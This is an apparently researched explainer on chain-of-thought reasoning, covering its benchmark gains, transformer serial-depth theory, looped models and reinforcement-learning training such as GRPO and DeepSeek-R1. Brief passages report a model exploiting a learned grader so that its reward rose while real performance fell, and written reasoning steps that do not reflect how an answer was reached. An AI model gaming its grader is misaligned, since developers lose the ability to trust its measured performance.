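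A tool can't help much if the model misreads the question. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in PaLM's written steps, its GSM8K score rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 percent.

All this evidence comes from prompting, so it doesn't show how much models can gain on other tasks from reinforcement learning that trains them to reason at length. The comparisons also give chain of thought more inference compute than direct answers. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair test would equalise the compute. The 0.7-point average gain outside mathematics and logic is even less impressive given that advantage.

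### Prompting models that already write steps

Newer models have learned from many step-by-step solutions and often write steps without a special prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares three models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mathstral specializes in mathematics, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general models. Qwen2.5 is better at reasoning than Llama 3.1. The table gives their GSM8K scores in percent.

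| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Llama 3.1 still needed prompting, because it sometimes gave an answer before working through the problem. The other two gained only about 2 points from the extra sentence, and worked examples made them worse. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the models by making them imitate an unfamiliar style. In support of this, Mathstral scored 83.6 percent when the 16 examples were its own earlier solutions, almost the same as with the question alone. Three small models on one test are limited evidence, but the result is a reason for caution about published scores, since developers often use worked examples when they report results for new models.

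The prompt's value has also become harder to measure, because models may write steps even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models with two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, they asked the model for only the final answer. For a "forced" answer, they also wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut the model off after 16 tokens, leaving no room for steps.

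On each of GSM8K and MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, 43 percent of the requested answers from 29 smaller, publicly downloadable models ran past 16 tokens. About two thirds of these long answers contained reasoning, and the rest mostly contained padding such as a restatement of the question. Even when the instruction forbade showing any working, a third of the answers were long.

The most accurate of the 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode switched off. Asking for steps raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over forcing it to give only the answer. Written steps helped this model, but the instruction to write them added little because the model already gave long answers to 79 percent of the questions when asked for the answer alone. The instruction could therefore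 make a real difference on only about 21 percent of the questions, and 21 percent of the 16.0-point gain is 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The 2.7-point figure is more useful for deciding whether to add the sentence to a prompt. The 16.0-point figure better shows how much the model depends on written reasoning, but it isn't a pure measure, because forcing an answer can disrupt some models in other ways.

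The choice of direct answer also affects conclusions about which models benefit. In about one in five pairs of models, it changed which model gained more. *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, had concluded that the prompt mainly helps models that don't reason unasked, often older or smaller ones. Ariel and colleagues note that this conclusion rests on requested answers, which understate the gain for models that do reason unasked. The conclusion may still be right as advice about prompts.

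The early results are also vulnerable to this problem, but less so. Wei and colleagues' comparison prompt contained eight problems with only their final answers, and Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 44 to 4 percent. Kojima and colleagues used no examples, and some of their gains depended heavily on how they asked for a direct answer. On StrategyQA, the direct score was 12.7 percent with one phrasing and 54.3 percent with another, so "Let's think step by step" raised the score by 42 points in the first case and lowered it by 2 in the second.

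Comparing answers with and without chain of thought is becoming artificial for the leading models. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought, over 9 times the training compute, came from PaLM models that otherwise answered without written steps. A current model's benchmark score normally includes the benefit of those steps, so a forecaster who multiplied its effective compute by 9 would count the same gain twice.

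### Written steps need not explain the answer

A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them, but they warned that a model can much more easily reach the right answer through wrong reasoning when there are only a few options to choose from. They also said it was still an open question what computation inside a model supports an answer.

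Pushkin and colleagues give an example in which a model's correct working did not change its answer. Llama 3.1 was asked how much water was in a mixture of two fruit drinks. It first answered 16 litres, then wrote steps that led to the correct total of 15, but continued and returned to 16. Researchers call steps that have no effect on the answer "epiphenomenal", and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for them in models trained to reason at length.

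## Why writing out steps lets a model compute more

A transformer produces each token with a forward pass, which sends its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to come later, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. Writing out steps gets around this limit because the model runs another forward pass for each new token, using the tokens it has already written as input.

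### One pass and many passes

In each layer, attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the information at each position. A layer takes only the output of the layer below it as input, so information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that in such a model the chain of thought is the only way to carry a result from a late layer back to an early one.

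A row of five cards shows why this matters:

| Instruction | Cards afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and third cards | C B A D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E C B A D |
| Swap the second and fifth cards | E D B A C |
| Move the last card to the front | C E D B A |
| Swap the first and third cards | D E C B A |

A model that writes down every row needs only the latest row and the next instruction to produce each new row, so the work per row stays the same however many instructions there are. A model that has to give the final row at once must work through the whole list of instructions within its layers.

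A model doesn't have to go through the list one instruction at a time, because any two neighbouring instructions combine into a single rearrangement. The first two, for example, together put the fifth, third, second, first and fourth cards in that order. A model could combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 6 rounds for 64 instructions and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

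Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, between one readable token and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding up eight numbers takes three rounds. Their upper bound on serial depth is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so the bound is only 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times the parameters.

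Researchers at Redwood Research use a similar measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give this approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model holds for each token) and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 86 per layer, or 6,880 in all. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters but raises the depth only to 7,200. Doubling the layers doubles both the parameters and the depth. Writing out a thousand tokens of working lets the model run a thousand passes in sequence, which allows a chain of nearly 7 million operations.

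Developers have mostly taken the last route. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open models, and that no open reasoning model exceeds a depth of 17,000.

### TC0, the limit without written steps

Theorists study what transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot compute by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Many gates can work at once, so a circuit of fixed depth finishes in the same number of parallel steps however long the input is. Adding a list of numbers and multiplying two long numbers are both in TC0.

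Without written steps, the transformers that theorists usually study can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with MAJORITY gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results and their conditions in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The number of layers must be fixed, and the number of bits per stored value can grow at most logarithmically with input length. The usual proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed depth. The circuits use MAJORITY gates to compute the averages in attention.

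Extra width does not remove this limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the width can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers that don't write out steps can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

The card problem probably lies outside TC0. David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of problems solved by circuits with two-input gates, whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the card problem at every length without writing out intermediate steps.

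### How many steps it takes

A few steps are not enough. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of n tokens. The table combines their results with the survey's.

| Steps allowed | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
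| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cards, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues' argument shows why a logarithmic number of steps adds so little. If each of ten steps is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can check them all at once and pick the one the model would have written. With a thousand steps there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, too many for any feasible circuit to check.

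For larger numbers of steps, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that moves along a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the head's current position, then finds the last time the head was there and retrieves the symbol written then.

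The construction needs a slightly idealised transformer. Attention has to average equally over the positions it selects and ignore the current one, and the rescaling of values inside a layer has to be a little more flexible than usual. The upper limits in the table don't depend on these details. Merrill and Sabharwal also acknowledge that running a large model for a number of steps that grows as a high power of n would take far too much computation to be practical.

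Li and colleagues proved a related result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing T steps. Each written token is the output of one gate. Suppose a circuit reverses its first input and then applies AND to the result and the second input. For the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 (the reverse of 0) and then 1 (1 AND 1). At every step, attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate. The circuit can have any depth, because writing a value down makes it available to the bottom layer again. The transformer's width only has to grow as the logarithm of the input length.

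This theorem is less relevant to actual language models because it allows a different transformer for each input length, with the list of gates built into the model. A trained language model has one set of parameters for all input lengths and has to infer a suitable procedure from the prompt.

The same team also trained transformers from scratch on four tasks, with new random problems at every training step. One task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, is in TC0. The other three probably need many steps in sequence: rearranging five items, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and working out the output of a random circuit. Without written steps, accuracy on the rearrangements mostly stayed around 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, transformers with very few layers could do these tasks, and a single layer was enough for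 repeated squaring.

Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the team trained a control model that learned to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions but did not read them back in. It did worse than the model with written steps on all three sequential tasks, especially with few layers. This agrees with a similar check that Nye and colleagues ran on scratchpads. But on the addition task with remainders, the control worked well up to moderate lengths.

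### Why added width does not replace added steps

Scaling laws relate loss to parameters and FLOP without distinguishing width from depth, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on its loss. This simplification is reasonable for average loss on ordinary text, since most tokens presumably don't depend on a long calculation. The LSTM in their comparison had more serial depth than the transformer, because it carries a running state from each token to the next, yet it was worse at predicting later tokens.

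Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that the simplification fails for reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles, because many of their blanks can be filled in independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others.

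Their definition of an inherently serial problem is stricter than Li and colleagues'. It excludes the card problem, because the pairing trick solves it in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with its length. A better example is Rule 110, in which the next state of each cell in a row depends on that cell and its two neighbours. As far as anyone knows, computing the thousandth row requires working through nearly all the rows before it. A shallow network may need exponentially more width to make up for its missing depth, and exponentially more training data.

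Simple scaling adds layers slowly. The number of parameters grows roughly as the number of layers times the square of the width. If a developer keeps layers and width in proportion and follows the Chinchilla ratio, ten times the training compute adds only about 50% more layers, and doubling the layers takes about 64 times the compute. A model that writes ten times as many tokens makes ten times as many passes in sequence, without any new training. On a long enough serial problem, the compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought would be enormous or undefined, and would vary with the length of the problem.

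This may partly explain why the gains from prompting were concentrated in mathematics and logic. It can't be the whole explanation, since a grade-school word problem needs only a few operations and a large model has dozens of layers.

### What the theorems leave open

A theorem about what a transformer can express concerns the best possible setting of its parameters. Training may never find that setting, so a proof that a transformer can solve a problem doesn't guarantee that a trained one will. Proofs that a transformer can't solve a problem do apply to trained models, because they rule out every setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate the formal results to the behaviour of trained models.

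The negative results are limited in a different way, since they apply only to sufficiently long inputs. An 80-layer model could in principle rearrange cards through a million instructions in one pass, if it learned the pairing trick in training and each of the 20 rounds took no more than four layers. Knowing that a model is limited to *TC0* therefore tells us little about what it can do at any particular length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) puts the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes half the time without written steps at roughly 8 minutes to 1 hour of human work, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

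The theorems also concern the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

The theoretical case for written steps also relies on unproved conjectures. Nobody has shown that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. If the two classes were equal, the case would be much weaker. One version of the argument, however, needs no conjecture. If each stored value has a fixed number of bits, a transformer without steps can only solve problems in a smaller class called AC0, which provably excludes the card problem. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, but many theorists find this version less informative because such a model can't even average evenly over a very long text.

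### Depth without text

A model can also do more sequential computation without writing out steps. A looped transformer sends its internal values through the same layers several times before it produces a token. In a September 2026 explainer, Sebastian Raschka gives the examples of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44, and one version of ByteDance's Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times for an effective depth of 192. Another approach, latent chain of thought, feeds the model's final internal values back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word.

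*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can repeat a block as often as the user chooses. According to Raschka, its score on a test of everyday situations levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on grade-school mathematics and programming improved with more. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern for written steps.

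Xu and Sato (2026) showed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a loop can compute all the gates at one level of a circuit together, so the number of loops has to match the circuit's depth. Written steps handle one gate at a time, so a model needs as many steps as the circuit has gates. Xu and Sato trained models on four tasks in which much of the work can be done in parallel. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

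| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether two points in a network are connected | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

For the 64 rearrangements, six loops were enough, matching the number of rounds the pairing trick takes. Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps somewhat favors loops, because each loop recomputes the whole text while a written step processes a single token. Xu and Sato reply that a loop and a written step take about the same time on modern hardware.

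In theory, written steps keep one advantage over loops. Because the model samples its tokens, it can run randomised algorithms, such as estimating the number of solutions to a problem from many random trials, whereas the loops in Xu and Sato's analysis are deterministic. If another unproved conjecture holds, written steps can approximate some counting problems that these loops can't.

Looping has a modest effect on loss. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study described by Raschka, compared looped and ordinary models with the same compute per token and about the same number of parameters. The looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, mentions studies with savings of 50 to 90 percent, but *SMELT*'s matched comparison is a better guide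 to the effect of looping itself.

Kahn also reports that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Raschka wrote, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is a small change compared with the depth added by a chain of thought with thousands of tokens. A latent chain of thought, whose steps people can't read, could make a much larger difference than a factor of two because it adds depth with every step, as a written one does.

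## Training models to reason at length

Written steps help only if they are good, and a prompt can do little to improve them because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Developers therefore began to train models to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning. A program checks the model's final answers, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 made these "reasoning models" famous in 2024, but the main techniques are older.

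### STaR: keeping the chains that reach the right answer

Nye and colleagues needed a worked solution for every problem they used to train models on scratchpads. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write nearly all the solutions itself. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they started with ten worked examples, 9,741 questions with answers but no working, and GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote a chain of thought for each question, and a program discarded every chain that ended in a wrong answer. The team fine-tuned the original model on the remaining chains, had the improved model try all the questions again, and repeated this until the scores levelled off.

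A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data, so the loop eventually stalls. To prevent this, the team told the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for steps leading to it. They then trained on those steps with the hint removed. In a separate test on addition, one round of training with such hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1 percent to 32 percent.

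On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt, 60.0 after fine-tuning on answers alone and 72.5 with STaR. A version of GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters scored 73.0 after fine-tuning on answers alone. On the word problems in GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's score only from 3.1 to 10.7 percent.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their filter approximates a standard method in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient:

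∇J = E[r × ∇log p(chain, answer | question)]

J is the expected share of correct answers, and ∇J is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to increase it. E is an average over sampled answers, p is the probability the model gives to a chain and its answer, and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wrong answers therefore contribute nothing to ∇J, just as the filter removes them.

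The filter checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, so some chains with bad reasoning get through. The starting model also has to do better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to improve this way even on addition.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released few details of o1's training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which covers two models. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while R1 also went through several rounds of fine-tuning. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. The table compares them with o1 and two models without a reasoning mode. Scores are in percent, except those for Codeforces, a programming competition site, which are contestant ratings.

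| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 74.6 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 759 | 2,061 | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

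The reasoning models did far better in mathematics and programming, but the differences on SimpleQA were much smaller. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, is an imperfect baseline. According to Epoch AI, it learned partly from an early version of R1, so its scores already include some benefit from reasoning training.

### Group-relative reinforcement learning, step by step

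DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which grades each answer against other answers to the same question. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47.

First, the model writes several answers, each with its own chain of thought. This example uses four, while DeepSeek used 16. Next, a program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. (DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.) The program then calculates each answer's advantage:

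advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 53 (forgets the overlap) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 53 (forgets the overlap) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 46 (miscounts the overlap) | 0 | −0.58 |

Here the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Finally, the training program adjusts the parameters to make every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the other three less likely. Unlike STaR, GRPO therefore trains on failed answers as well as successful ones.

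Two brakes keep the model from changing too fast. The algorithm maximises the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL

The ratio ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding changes in ρ beyond a set range. With ε = 0.2, for example, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one update adds nothing further to the objective. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which allowed a large total change.

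Every token in an answer gets the same credit. If a chain contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training also reinforces the mistake. This should matter less over many samples, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. An older algorithm, PPO, gives finer credit by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that such predictions are especially hard for long chains, because later steps may contradict earlier ones.

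The advantages also depend on how hard the question is. If three of the four answers were right, each would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. With 16 samples, a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of producing at least one right answer. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6 percent.

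The method needs answers that a program can check reliably. DeepSeek avoided grading reasoning with a second neural network, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. When it tried a learned grader for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell.

### Longer answers and better scores

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, and reached 86.7 percent with a majority vote among its answers. On MATH, its accuracy soon reached 90 to 95 percent on the easier problems and rose from about 55 to 90 percent on the hardest level.

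The answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy that the model discovered on its own, but the training setup also contributed. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The base model's pre-training data also contained many examples of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

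Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip), which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 percent of the compute used for pre-training. In the Chinchilla formula with its original constants, 3.75 percent more pre-training compute would lower the part of the loss above E by only about half a percent. The formula gives no reason to expect R1-Zero's 62-point gain on a mathematics competition.

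R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for sticking to one language, and then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, which it also used to train several smaller models. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning chains that had passed a correctness filter much like STaR's. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. These stages raised the AIME score by only two points over R1-Zero's, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

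### What reasoning training is worth in compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning training improved models about as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would. The estimate compared a few pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a counterpart trained to reason. For each pair, Epoch AI placed the reasoning model's score on an S-shaped curve fitted to models from the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.

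On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Epoch AI repeated the calculation with other OpenAI models and two mathematics tests, the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of AIME. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second was the first with reasoning training added. The estimates for Claude ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10, and those for OpenAI's models were broadly similar. On these benchmarks, the gain from reasoning training is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer.

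Users could switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, so Epoch AI could also divide the gain into two parts. About half came from training, without extended thinking, and the other half came from longer thinking. The two parts multiply, so a tenfold gain would consist of two gains of roughly 3.2 times each.

Epoch AI compared such pairs of models on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both. The reasoning models scored essentially no higher on about 10 percent of the benchmarks and more than five points higher on most of the others. They were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. These gains were broader than those Sprague and colleagues found for prompting, but benchmarks mostly contain closed questions that are easy to check, the kind these models train on.

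Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method "quite suspicious". The gain depends on how long the model is allowed to think, and matching reasoning models to their base models is partly guesswork. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. There were few data points, and some test questions may have leaked into training data. Later models in a family also have better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so attributing all their improvement to compute makes the curves too steep and understates the gain from reasoning. The estimated tenfold gain is best read as an order of magnitude.

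### How much comes from spending more per answer

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the gain comes from inference compute. He used Epoch AI's data on the two Claude models but noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote at least twice as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Epoch AI had counted the benefit of those extra tokens as part of the gain from training.

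Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its answer length and found nearly straight lines. He used each line to estimate the score the model would get if its answers were as short as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. He attributed the difference between that score and the older model's actual score to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers. The table gives the results in percentage points.

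| Test | Total gain | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Answers had up to 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning initially used so little of the training compute that developers could increase that amount tenfold or more before doubling the total, but a thirtyfold increase in compute that recurs with every answer is much harder to sustain.

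Ord's figures contradict Epoch AI's even split less directly than they seem to, because he divides percentage points while Epoch AI divides a compute multiplier. The two units give different splits when scores follow an S-shaped curve. Ord's straight lines also can't continue to 100 percent, but he says the training gain is still the smaller part with S-shaped curves.

A more serious objection is that the training and the extra tokens work together. As Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning teaches the model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have used them well, then neither the training nor the tokens alone would have produced the 28 points on MATH. A fuller test would give the older model the same token budget, perhaps by taking a vote among 30 of its answers.

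*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) compared 20 publicly released models, each trained with reinforcement learning, with the models that training started from, using fixed token limits. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in scores came from whether a model finished its answer within the limit. On problems where reinforcement learning had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68 percent and the starting models 44 percent. The starting models reached 80 percent when Yang raised their limit to 64,000 tokens.

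This supports Ord, since more tokens could largely replace the training. But all 20 starting models already wrote long chains of thought, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary model would do with 64,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning also had a benefit that token limits can't explain. Sixteen of the trained models came from starting models that nearly always finished within the token limit, and all 16 became more reliable on physics problems, by about 3 points on average. Ord is probably right about where the costs fall, but the shares in his table are weaker evidence of what caused the gains.

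### Reinforcement learning gets its own scaling laws

Once developers began to spend more on reinforcement learning, they needed to predict its results. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem and proposed this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after reinforcement learning with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants with the same names in the Chinchilla formula.) Suppose R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.60, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The formula predicts 0.40 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 after 8,000 and 0.58 after 32,000.

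In their largest test, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. They measured R on 1,000 problems set aside from the same collection.

Some design choices raised the ceiling, A, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Changing how the advantages were scaled made little difference to the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so researchers running small experiments could pick the wrong method unless they also estimated A.

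This law predicts less than Chinchilla does. It applies to one model and one set of training problems, and developers can fit it only once the run is under way. Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the early results made the fits less stable. A developer can use the formula to decide whether to continue a run, but not to forecast what reinforcement learning will do for a model that doesn't exist yet. The team says the natural next step is to develop laws that include model size and pre-training compute.

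Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether curves fitted to the early part of a training run could predict later scores on outside benchmarks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and programming, fitted the curves, and then continued each run to nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

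They also tried a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. Later, the mathematics run followed the simpler law more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as Khatri and colleagues' formula predicts. A good fit early in a run therefore doesn't show whether a ceiling is near. Mlodozeniec and Frei found a similar problem in pre-training laws.

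### New abilities or existing ones

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The difference matters for forecasting, because in the second case pre-training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which is the case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

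To see why k matters, suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving any problem on a test on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves half the problems 80 percent of the time and never solves the rest. Its score rises from 5 to 40 percent with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99 to 50 percent with a hundred.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models solved more as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The team concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find correct solutions more often but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by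 contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

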